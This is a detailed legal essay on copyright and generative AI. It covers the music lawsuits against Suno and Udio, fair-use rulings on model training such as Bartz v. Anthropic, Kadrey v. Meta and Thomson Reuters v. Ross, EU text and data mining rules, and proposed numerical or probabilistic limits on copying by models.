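Two federal courts have considered nearly the same claim by independent musicians and reached different results. In *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a proposed class action in New York against Udio's maker, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled in May 2026. He dismissed the claim that Udio prepared derivative works but allowed the musicians to amend it (MLex, *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians*, 2026). Following his earlier ruling in Sony's case, he kept a separate claim that Udio had bypassed the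 technical protections of YouTube and Spotify to collect songs. That claim does not depend on Udio's outputs.

In the parallel case against Suno in Massachusetts, the output claim survived. Suno objected that the musicians had not identified any output similar to one of their own songs, but the judge did not require that at this stage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026). It was enough that the musicians described the model as built to mirror its training songs, quoted Suno's chief executive on what the model could do, and listed about 100 outputs that closely resembled other people's songs.

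That is a generous standard. Models memorize some works far more than others, so 100 copies of famous songs are weak evidence that a model reproduces the songs of an obscure country singer whose records few websites carry. The ruling may still be sensible as a first step, because only Suno can search its logs for the musicians' songs. At trial, each musician would need an output that matches one of their own songs.

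Sony is the only major record company still suing Udio, since Universal and Warner have settled. It filed a second suit in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). The complaint (Sony Music, 2026) argues that Udio's service is designed to output music that replaces human recordings, and it emphasises this more than any resemblance to those recordings. It cites Udio's boast that a prominent producer sampled one of its users' tracks, probably "BBL Drizzy", which Metro Boomin used in 2024. But a track can compete with Sony's catalogue without copying any of it, and the recording copyright doesn't prohibit that kind of competition. The complaint's argument is therefore better suited to the dispute over whether training was fair use than to a claim that a particular output infringes.

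Courts have not decided whether the Sixth Circuit's strict rule would apply to a generated fragment. The argument in *Bridgeport* that sampling is never accidental does not fit a Suno user who gets one second of a famous shout without asking for it. The court's reading of the statute would still cover the shout, because that reading does not depend on the user's intentions.

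## Copying whole works for training and the fair use defence

Music producers who sample copy a few seconds of a record and sell them to the public in a new song, whereas AI developers copy entire works and generally try to keep those works out of what users see. The de minimis doctrine doesn't help developers with the training copies, because a company that copies a whole novel into a dataset has taken all of its protected expression.

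In *Newton*, the court compared the copied part with the original work, not with the new one. By that measure, a developer that copies a whole novel has copied 100 per cent, even if the novel is a trivial part of the dataset. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and a 100,000-word novel has roughly 130,000, less than a hundred-millionth of the total. A developer without a licence would have to rely on fair use, where the amount copied is only the third of four factors and a judge weighs it against the purpose of the copying.

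### Private copies and public snippets

This kind of defence follows *Authors Guild v. Google*. Google scanned more than 20 million books, mostly from large libraries, without asking the authors. Anyone could search the scans, but for most books in copyright Google displayed only snippets around the search term. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, argued that copying every word had to count against Google. Judge Pierre Leval wrote for the appeals court in New York that the size of Google's own copy mattered less than "the amount and substantiality of what is thereby made accessible to a public" that might use it in place of the book.

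Google could show exactly how little that was:

- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or about three lines.
- A search displayed at most three snippets from a book, and repeating the search displayed the same three.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten.
- It displayed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or short poems, where a few lines may be all the reader wants.

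Researchers working for the authors spent weeks entering search terms and recovered no more than 16 per cent of any book, in scattered pieces. Leval added that a continuous block of that size would have raised a very different question. He accepted that Google would cost authors some sales, for example when a student needed only a date that a snippet contained. But copyright does not protect facts such as dates, so that loss did not count as harm to the copyright.

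The same court reached the opposite result in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded nearly all the broadcasts of more than a thousand television and radio channels and let its business customers search the recordings, which the judges considered somewhat transformative. But customers could also watch an unlimited number of clips of up to ten minutes each, which is longer than most news items. Google had also copied whole works, but it let its users see much less of them.

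No AI developer can state its limits as precisely as Google did, because what a user gets from a language model depends on the prompt, the number of attempts and the filters. Researchers extracted 4 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from GPT-4.1, well below Google's 16 per cent, but the extracted text included an unbroken stretch of 821 words, while no Google snippet was longer than a few lines.

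### Anthropic's two libraries

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had collected. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including the Books3 dataset and files from shadow libraries, websites that offer free downloads of books without permission. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both sets of copies in a central library and trained its Claude models on selections from it.

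Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer and learns from books without reproducing them. The authors had not alleged that Claude had given any user a copy of their work, and Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent that. On the third factor, Alsup followed Leval and found that copying whole books was reasonable, given how much text a model needs and that none of the authors' text reached the public.

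Alsup also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the trained models had kept compressed copies of the books. On his reasoning, memorization inside the model did not by itself defeat the defence. But he wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case, and that authors could still bring one. Within about three months of his ruling, researchers had extracted almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That book was not at issue in *Bartz*, and ordinary customers don't behave like those researchers, but the result shows how much the ruling depended on what the authors had chosen to allege.

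Alsup assessed the library separately from the training, an approach that Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) praised as nuanced. He ruled that scanning a purchased book was fair use because it only replaced a paper copy with a searchable one, but that downloading a pirated book to keep in a permanent library was not. He did not accept that the pirated files were really for training, because Anthropic had kept some of them even after deciding not to train on them. Since the company had no right to hold the pirated copies, almost any amount of copying would have been too much. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books.

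### About 50 words from thirteen authors

In the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had tried to negotiate licences with publishers, then downloaded the books from shadow libraries and trained its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for the company, but he did so reluctantly. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, and that these authors had made the wrong arguments.

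He treated the downloading differently from Alsup. Because Meta had downloaded the books to train on them, he considered the downloading and the training together, and the piracy did not decide the matter. It would have counted more against Meta if the downloads had helped keep the shadow libraries running, but the authors had no evidence of that. He left for later a separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of the books while downloading them.

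The authors' first argument about market harm was that Llama could reproduce their books. But even with prompts designed to extract training data, Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of them, which Chhabria concluded was too little to matter. Fifty words is 0.06 per cent of a 90,000-word novel and a sixth of what *The Nation* quoted from Gerald Ford's memoirs, and nobody would read 50 words instead of buying the book.

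Cooper and colleagues' tests of Llama are consistent with this finding for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. They report a much higher figure for Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it measures what the weights contain, whereas Chhabria was concerned with what a user could get. Llama also generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, however, so the 50-word ceiling depended on which authors had sued.

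If J. K. Rowling had been a plaintiff and had presented the extraction evidence, the third-factor analysis would have resembled the one in *TVEyes* more than the one in *Google*. Meta could still have argued that hardly anyone uses Llama to read Harry Potter, but it could not have relied on a 50-word ceiling.

### Market dilution

Chhabria also rejected the authors' second argument, that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Every fair use deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so counting the fee would make the fourth factor circular. Alsup refused to count it too.

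Chhabria favoured the theory of market dilution. A model trained on novels can help people produce enormous numbers of new ones, which may draw buyers away from human authors even if they copy nobody's sentences. Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta* describes this as indirect substitution, in which a reader picks an AI-generated thriller instead of a moderately successful human one. Chhabria expected the effect to vary by type of work. Famous novelists would probably keep their readers, but a flood of generated books might stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought a model that generates high-quality images at will could do more damage in its market.

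His theory could not help these authors because they had hardly raised it. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and relied mostly on press reports about generated books on Amazon, while Meta produced data showing that Llama had not reduced their sales. Mass Law Blog worked out what a later plaintiff would have to prove:

- The defendant's own model can and does produce full-length works in the plaintiff's genre.
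- Those works reach the market in large numbers.
- Readers choose them instead of the plaintiff's.
- The model competes well because it trained on protected expression, and not because it trained on books in the public domain.
- The loss is visible in sales, prices or similar data.

The fourth step may be the hardest, because an author would have to show that a model trained without the protected books would have written noticeably worse thrillers. Even then, the damage might come from modern thrillers as a whole, with her own book contributing almost nothing.

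Alsup had dismissed the dilution theory two days earlier. He compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing works, and said copyright law was not concerned with that kind of competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because no schoolchild lets a single person mass-produce books. He seems right about the difference in scale, but that doesn't answer Alsup's legal point. In older cases the lost sales came from a work that resembled the original, while dilution counts sales lost to works that resemble it only in genre, which copyright has never protected. In the theory's favour, the fourth factor concerns the effect of the *use*, and training is the use at issue. The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed a form of the theory in its 2025 report on training.

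If other courts adopt dilution, a developer could lose a fair use case even if its outputs contain no copied sentences. An appeals court has now reached that result through more conventional reasoning.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online legal research service. Anyone may copy court opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law in an opinion. They try to keep each headnote under 800 characters, and clicking one takes the reader to the passage it summarises.

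Ross Intelligence was a start-up founded by three computer science students from Toronto. Its product let lawyers ask a question in plain English and returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions. It did not generate text, and users never saw a headnote.

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes in detail the training material, where the copying took place. Ross hired the company LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. To save effort, the writers took many of the questions from headnotes. Suppose a headnote read "A landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach waives the right to evict for that breach." A writer could turn it into a question by moving a few words, and the passage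 Westlaw had linked to the headnote would become the "great" answer.

Ross's expert acknowledged that the questions for 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared the questions, headnotes and opinions himself. For 2,243 headnotes, he thought the question was so close to the headnote and so different from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

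Judge Stephanos Bibas, who normally sits on the Third Circuit appeals court, had left fair use to a jury in 2023. In his February 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Quoting Leval's test, he found that the third factor favoured Ross because no headnotes appeared in the final outputs, as the law firm FKKS explained. But he gave more weight to his findings that Ross had built a competitor to Westlaw and had harmed a potential market for legal training data.

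The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross charged prices in line with Westlaw's, advertised direct comparisons with it and hoped to replace it, and some law firms did switch. Training a program on the headnotes was only an intermediate step towards that competing service, and the panel called the use "minimally transformative at best" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

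The panel may also have been stricter than the trial judge about the amount copied. Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) lists substantial copying among the panel's grounds, along with Ross's commercial purpose and the harm to the headnotes' value and potential markets. If the panel did count the amount against Ross, it departed from Leval's approach, because no headnote text reached the public.

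A defendant can therefore win on the third factor, as Ross did at trial, and still lose the case. The volume copied in private does not predict the result either. Even at the 800-character limit, all 2,243 headnotes would have come to about 300,000 words, the length of three or four novels. Anthropic trained on far more text and won on that point.

| Case | What the defendant copied | What users could get | Result |
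|---|---|---|---|
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | More than 20 million whole books | Scattered snippets, at most 16% of a book | Fair use |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | Nearly all of Fox's broadcasts | Any number of clips of up to ten minutes | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Millions of books, pirated or bought | No copies alleged | Training fair use, pirated library not |
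| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Thirteen authors' books | About 50 words | Fair use, on the evidence presented |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) | 2,243 headnotes | No headnotes | Not fair use |

### How far the Ross ruling reaches

Authors Alliance, a non-profit for writers who want their work to circulate widely, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the panel misapplied the merger doctrine and did a disservice to fair use. Under that doctrine, if there are only a few ways to express an idea, copyright does not protect any of them, because protection would in effect cover the idea itself. A headnote has to state a point of law briefly and accurately, and Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, so there may be few good ways to write one.

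The panel thought editors had enough choice, since they decide which legal issue a headnote covers, which facts and reasoning to include and how to describe the point. That standard is low, and many headnotes probably meet it, but the barest restatements of a court's holding are harder to defend. Merger matters little to most AI cases, however, because no one claims that there are only a few ways to write a novel or a love song. A higher court that accepted the objection would therefore clear Ross without helping Meta or Anthropic.

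Matthew Sag criticised the trial ruling on fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), arguing that it barely explained why Ross differed from Google. Both made private copies, and both showed users something other than the copied expression. Leval's reasoning could also support Ross. He held that sales lost because a user obtained unprotected material do not count against fair use, and Ross's customers left Westlaw for a tool that gave them public court opinions.

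Ross's copying can reasonably be distinguished from Google's, because Google did not compete with the books it scanned, whereas Ross copied Westlaw's editorial work to build a replacement for Westlaw. In cases from the 1990s, courts allowed companies to copy whole computer programs in private because that was the only way to learn how to make compatible products. Ross, however, could have paid people to write 2,243 questions from the opinions. It copied the headnotes instead because, in one witness's words, they offered an "easy way" to frame questions.

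The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reads the ruling as a warning to AI companies in general (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). In October 2026 the group also filed a brief against OpenAI in the New York litigation, arguing that training is not transformative, that a real market for training licences exists, that Google's scanning was different, and that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against a developer (Copyright Alliance, 2026).

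According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the panel stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in those cases almost immediately. A generative model writes new text, which gives its developer a better claim to a transformative purpose than Ross had, but the model can also output copies, which Ross's tool could not.

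The ruling will probably matter most where a product competes directly with the works it trained on. A general chatbot is a poor substitute for a particular novel, but a music generator that sells songs to people who would otherwise license recordings is much closer to Ross. Sony's complaint describes Udio in roughly this way. The music industry evidently saw the connection, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists briefs supporting Thomson Reuters from both the record companies' and music publishers' associations.

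Where a case is filed may matter too, as it does in music sampling. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, where many American technology companies are incorporated and so can generally be sued. This gives copyright owners a reason to file there, although defendants can ask to move a case elsewhere.

The question remains open outside the Third Circuit. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described it as unsettled on 5 November 2026, and no other appeals court appears to have decided it by early December. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that argues training is fair use, calls the New York litigation the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the matter. In that litigation, Judge Stein will have extraction evidence that Judge Chhabria lacked, namely the New York Times's examples of copied articles.

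### Text and data mining in the EU

The amount copied hardly matters under the European rules on training. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works, including whole works, for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns, on two main conditions. The user must have lawful access to the work, which should rule out pirated books, and the rightholder must not have opted out. For material published online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural institutions can mine works for scientific research even if the rightholder objects.

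Lawmakers wrote these rules before chatbots were common, and some copyright owners deny that they cover generative models at all. The EU's AI Act suggests that they do, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse a dataset. It refused to extend the exception to the lyrics of nine songs that the model had memorized, because storing lyrics goes beyond analysing them. Keeping lyrics in a model's weights can therefore infringe copyright even if the exception covered the earlier copying.

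## Whether a fixed numerical limit could work

No ruling on training or outputs sets a number of words or seconds that anyone may safely copy. A number would be convenient because a chatbot company can program its software to stop after 30 matching words, but cannot program it to stop when the copying becomes substantial.

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. In *Bridgeport*, the Sixth Circuit required a licence for any sample, which is a rule that sets the limit at zero. Everyone knows in advance what is allowed, but even trivial fragments are forbidden. The ordinary American and European tests are standards. They let a judge consider what the copied part contributes to the original, but the parties learn the answer only after a lawsuit. A numerical limit above zero is a rule that allows small uses, but the number is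 hard to choose.

### The case for a strict rule, applied to models

The Sixth Circuit judges wanted "something approximating a bright-line test". According to their opinion, which Cronin reprints with a commentary, they limited the ruling to digital sampling partly because they knew little about the technology, and they left it to others to extend the reasoning by analogy. Some of their reasons apply to generative models much more than others.

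The claim that sampling is never accidental is true of a producer who picks a record and copies from it. It is also true of a developer who downloads Books3, and of a researcher who gives a model each page of *The Great Gatsby* to get the page that follows. But nobody at Meta chose which books Llama would memorize, and the user who received "American Pie" from Claude had asked for a new song.

Accidental copying can still infringe. In 1976 a federal judge ruled that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", although he believed that Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously. Harrison knew the older song and might have noticed the resemblance, but a chatbot user can't recognize text copied from a novel they have never read. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) notes that users have no feasible general way to find out whether an output infringes. A strict rule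 would therefore punish users for something they can't avoid. Such a rule is fairer to developers, who know that models memorize some of their training data and can test for it, even if they can't predict which works will be memorized.

The judges also expected the cost of replaying a passage in a studio to keep licence fees down. Text has no equivalent, because retyping a paragraph copies the same words. A developer can train on another publisher's books if one charges too much, but a user who wants a particular song's lyrics will accept no substitute. The prediction may not have held even for music. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, reports that licensing became far more expensive after *Bridgeport* and an earlier ruling, although in Watson's data the main fall in sampling came in 1991.

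Another argument for a zero limit on sampling was that even a tiny sample must be worth something, since the producer chose to take it. That doesn't follow when a model reproduces a passage nobody chose. A zero limit would also be harder to apply to text, because a short match may be a coincidence, whereas a sample is always copied from a recording.

The argument from enforcement is stronger for generative models. The trial judge in *Bridgeport* had hundreds of cases to decide, while ChatGPT gives billions of answers a day and its software has to decide within moments whether to show each one. That is a good reason to use a test that a computer can apply, but not to set the limit at zero.

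### Numbers that researchers and software companies use

Memorization researchers require a fifty-token match only as evidence that a model memorized a passage. Researchers who look for a legally meaningful length don't agree on one. Cooper points out that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counts spans longer than 20 words as substantial, yet treats a 26-word span from an unmodified chatbot as a sign of minimal memorization.

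Other numbers are used to compare methods for reducing copying. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which presents one such method, uses six measures. One flags an output if its word overlap with the original scores at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another adds up the copied runs of six words or more. The methods would probably rank much the same with a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5, so the choice of 0.4 has no legal significance.

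Coding assistants use a numerical limit to decide which suggestions to show. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub. It hides any suggestion that matches. GitHub once estimated that about 1 per cent of suggestions contained a match longer than 150 characters. This limit is only a few lines of code, but a much lower one would block ordinary work because there is often just one sensible way to write a line.

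A system can also respond to a match by identifying the source instead of blocking the output. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool that searches the web for the likely source of generated code and shows it to the programmer, along with its licence. That is often enough for open-source code, which people may reuse if they follow the licence terms. It would rarely help with a novel, whose publisher offers no such licence.

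All these measures work well on literal copying. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on public-domain texts and then tested it on the same passages. In the Dutch test, about nine in ten outputs were exact copies, while models without the fine-tuning scored close to zero. Disguised copying is harder to detect, because an AI agent that has a whole program in front of it can rewrite it until few lines match. A low similarity score therefore doesn't show that the new program was written independently (*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, 2026).

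No single length limit suits every kind of work. Haviv and colleagues explain that courts remove the unprotected elements of a work and then ask how much protected expression remains. A news article usually has thin protection, which covers only near-identical copying. A novel has thick protection, so a retelling that takes its characters and plot may infringe without repeating five words in a row. Judge Stein let a claim of this kind proceed over ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*, although the summary would have passed any limit based on word count.

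### Fifteen seconds and 160 characters in Germany

German law sets numerical thresholds for copying, but only for uploads to large platforms such as YouTube. A 2019 EU directive made these platforms responsible for what their users post, so they compare uploads with files that rightholders supply. Software is bad at recognising parody and quotation, so a strict filter would block many lawful posts.

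The German answer is a presumption, in sections 9 to 12 of the platform act (GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* has the text). The presumption covers an upload that uses less than half of someone else's work and combines it with other material. In addition, either the user has marked the post as lawful, for instance as a pastiche, or the use is minor. A minor use earns the user little or no money and stays within these limits:

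- 15 seconds of a film or an audio track
- 160 characters of text
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic

Brelle (2021), in *Update Urheberrecht*, writes that the platform first looks for a match, then for a licence, then for a label from the user, and then considers whether the use is minor.

A post that passes stays online until someone complains and the platform has dealt with the complaint. Meanwhile the platform owes the author payment, and the author can still win the complaint. If a trusted rightholder's staff have reviewed the post and say that it seriously harms sales, the platform must block it at once. The 15-second limit therefore determines what happens to a post before anyone has decided whether it infringes. In comments on the draft law, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich linked the minor-use provision to the directive's proportionality requirements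 and its bans on overblocking and general monitoring.

An early draft would have made non-commercial uses of up to 20 seconds of audio or 1,000 characters of text lawful outright, in return for payment. The final act cut the text limit by more than four-fifths and only presumed such uses to be lawful. These changes probably owe more to bargaining between rightholders, platforms and users than to evidence about how much text can be copied without harming an author.

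The German scheme would be hard to transfer to chatbots because it depends on publication. A musician can find a 12-second clip on YouTube and complain about it, but a chatbot's answer goes to one person and the author never sees it. Without complaints, the provisional presumption that a use is allowed would in practice become permanent.

### How a minimum became a maximum

American teachers have had a numerical allowance for classroom photocopying since 1976, when groups representing educators, authors and publishers agreed on guidelines as Congress was finishing the Copyright Act. A teacher could hand out a complete poem of fewer than 250 words or a complete article of fewer than 2,500. From a longer prose work, the limit was 1,000 words or 10 per cent, whichever was less, though a teacher could always copy 500 words. There was also a cap on how many times a teacher could make such copies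 in one course and term. The stated purpose of the guidelines was "to state the minimum and not the maximum standards of educational fair use".

Many institutions treated the guidelines as the maximum anyway. Publishers sued New York University in 1982, and the university settled the next year by adopting a policy based on the guidelines, which generally required staff to get permission to copy more. Other universities wrote similar policies, understandably, since a university lawyer can vouch for copying that stays within a 1,000-word limit but not for copying that exceeds it.

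Judges gave the guidelines some weight too. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the full Sixth Circuit ruled against a copy shop that sold packs of course readings. The majority accepted that the guidelines did not have the force of law, but counted it against the shop that even its shortest excerpt, about 8,000 words, far exceeded them. The guidelines set only a minimum for permitted copying, so exceeding them should prove nothing by itself. The shop would probably have lost anyway, because it was a business and had copied as much as 30 per cent of one book.

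The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, rejected a fixed limit on copying in *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014). Georgia State University had put book excerpts online for its students, and the trial judge had allowed up to 10 per cent of a book, or one chapter if the book had ten or more chapters. The appeals court held that fair use must be judged work by work, so no percentage could decide how much copying was allowed. An American limit that binds courts would therefore probably have to come from Congress.

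If Congress guaranteed that 50 words of output were safe, chatbot companies might well set 50 words as their limit. A chatbot could then refuse to give a student a 90-word quotation from a novel for an essay, although the quotation would very likely be fair use. By Gibson's argument about sample licences, the damage could spread as courts came to see anything longer than 50 words as something people normally pay for.

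### A limit on probability

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose limiting the chance of copying instead of its length. They compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. If the safe model happens to write the same passage, that is coincidence, which copyright law permits. A model is near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, it satisfies this condition:

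P(passage from the model) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(passage from the safe model)

The number k limits how far the model may depart from the safe model, in bits. At k = 0, the model can be no more likely than the safe model to produce the passage, and each additional bit doubles the permitted probability.

Suppose the safe model gives a fifty-token passage from a novel a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an average of 25 per cent per token, and gives the invented twelve-word chorus about the porch light a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, because it is much shorter. The table shows the highest probability that the condition allows for each.

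| k | Permitted multiple of the safe model's probability | Fifty tokens of the novel | The chorus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in a billion |
| 30 | About a billion | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 40 | About a trillion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | No limit |
| 90 | About 10²⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | No limit |

At k = 30, the novelist is very well protected but the songwriter is not. Vyas and colleagues accept that the right k depends on the type of work, since a poem and an image need different amounts of information to count as protected expression. They also suggest ten pages of output might acceptably contain 100 words from a protected work if the words are spread out, but perhaps not if they fall within one 200-word stretch. Someone has to make these choices without help from the formula.

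Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. A developer splits the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose one model reproduces a poem half the time, the other reproduces a different poem half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Each poem has a probability of practically zero in the model that wasn't trained on it, so the combined model almost never reproduces either. Every other output becomes at most twice as likely, which gives k = 1.

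A variant starts with a model trained on all the data. It generates an answer, compares the answer's probability under that model with its probability under the safe models, and generates another if the ratio is too high. This filters answers by the ratio instead of by matching words.

### Objections to near access-freeness

The condition limits each answer separately. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy it and still reveal its entire training set over many questions. Suppose the safe model answers every question with a random 0 or 1. A model that always gives the correct next binary digit of a stored book is at most twice as likely as the safe model to give any particular answer, so it meets the condition with k = 1. At eight digits per character, a user could extract an exact copy of a 1,800-character page with 14,400 questions.

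Cohen's other proof needs only one prompt, which describes the ideas of a work without using any of its words. Cohen's example describes Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* as rhyming advice about getting through life. Suppose the first half-model always answers this prompt with the book, while the second gives the book a tiny probability and other texts the rest. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each text, which is zero for everything except the book. Rescaling then raises the book's probability to 100 per cent, so the combined model recites it every time. The guarantee technically holds, because the construction lets k vary with the prompt, but for this prompt k is too large to be a useful limit.

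Cohen built these models to show that the definition can fail, and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But realistic systems can be attacked too. Cohen cites work by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who could reliably get an image generator with a version of this protection to produce an infringing picture by prompting it repeatedly.

The legal objection is that a supposedly safe model can still learn a novel's famous lines from other sources. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a copier cannot defend itself by saying it would otherwise have copied the same words from somewhere else. To keep those lines out, developers would have to find every quotation and adaptation of each work before splitting the data, which is impractical for the enormous datasets used to train large models.

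*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) offers a guarantee for selecting outputs that doesn't depend on their length. If software draws eight candidate answers from a safe model and picks one, no answer can become more than eight times as likely as it was under the safe model, so k is at most 3 (log₂ 8).

### Protecting careful users

Cohen proposes protecting users who do nothing to cause the copying. The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product without seeing the original. If a user would be very unlikely to produce something too similar to a work with the help of a model that had never had access to it, the test requires that the user also be very unlikely to do so with the real model.

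Cohen shows that developers can achieve this with differential privacy, a training method that uses random noise to limit the influence of any single item in the dataset. The dataset must also contain at most one item based on each protected work. The real risk is then at most about e^ε × N × β, where ε measures how weak the privacy protection is, N is the number of protected works that the data give access to, and β is the user's clean-room risk.

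With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the clean-room risk is multiplied by about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one in ten risk of copying, which requires a clean-room risk of about one in 300 million. Stephen King, writing a bestseller, might accept only one in a billion, which requires about one in 3 × 10¹⁶. These requirements come from the formula, and the figures Cohen prints are looser. Cohen guesses that a conscientious person can reduce the clean-room risk to between one in a million and one in a billion. The guarantee could therefore work for the toast but not for King, and Cohen suggests that King could do without the model.

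Cohen also suggests a simpler numerical test for deciding who should pay when copying happens. The company would pay if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could count the copies afterward, without anyone having to reconstruct what the user was thinking. But a model can also memorize a work that appears only once, so some authors whose work was copied would have no claim against the company under this test.

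### A duty without a number

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets no numerical limit on copying. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent a model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn about them in the documentation for open-source models, and give rightholders a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

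A March 2025 draft referred to models that "repeatedly" produce infringing outputs, which would at least have raised the question of how often is too often. The final version leaves that word out. A company still has to decide what its filter blocks, so it has to set a numerical limit, which it usually doesn't publish. The advantage is that the company can set different limits for lyrics and news articles, and change them as extraction methods improve.

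### Four cases under each rule

The table applies these rules to four examples. The drum hit is an unaltered half-second of an ordinary snare from an old record. The lyric line is the porch light chorus, sung once, which is 12 words (57 characters) of a 120-word song. The fifty tokens are 37 words, or about 200 characters, from the middle of a novel. The complete lyric is the full text of the song. Some of the rules don't actually cover these examples, so the table shows what would happen if they did.

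| Rule | Drum hit | Lyric line | Fifty tokens of a novel | Complete lyric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A licence for any copying, as in *Bridgeport* | Infringes, unless a single sound is exempt | Infringes | Infringes | Infringes |
| Ordinary US test | Probably lawful | Strong claim | Probably too little | Infringes |
| EU copyright law | Infringes, on a literal reading | Strong claim | Infringes if the words are the author's own creation | Infringes |
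| Fifty-token research test | Not applicable | Too short to count | Counts, if probable enough | Counts |
| 150-character filter | Not applicable | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| German platform limits, non-commercial post | Stays online | Stays online | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| 1976 classroom guidelines | Not applicable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if it counts as a poem |
| Near access-freeness, k = 30 | Hardly restricts similar sounds | At most 1 in 1,000 | Practically never | Practically never |

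The table has no row for the EU code because the code's duty follows EU copyright law. Nearly every rule treats copying the complete lyric as too much. The classroom guidelines allow it only because they were written for teachers making photocopies.

The lyric line is the hardest case for a fixed numerical limit. The songwriter has a strong claim in both the United States and the EU, yet the line is short enough to pass every length limit. Aerni, Rando and colleagues found that chatbots' ordinary answers contain many strings about as long as this line that are already online, so a limit low enough to catch a 57-character chorus would also catch a great deal of ordinary prose.

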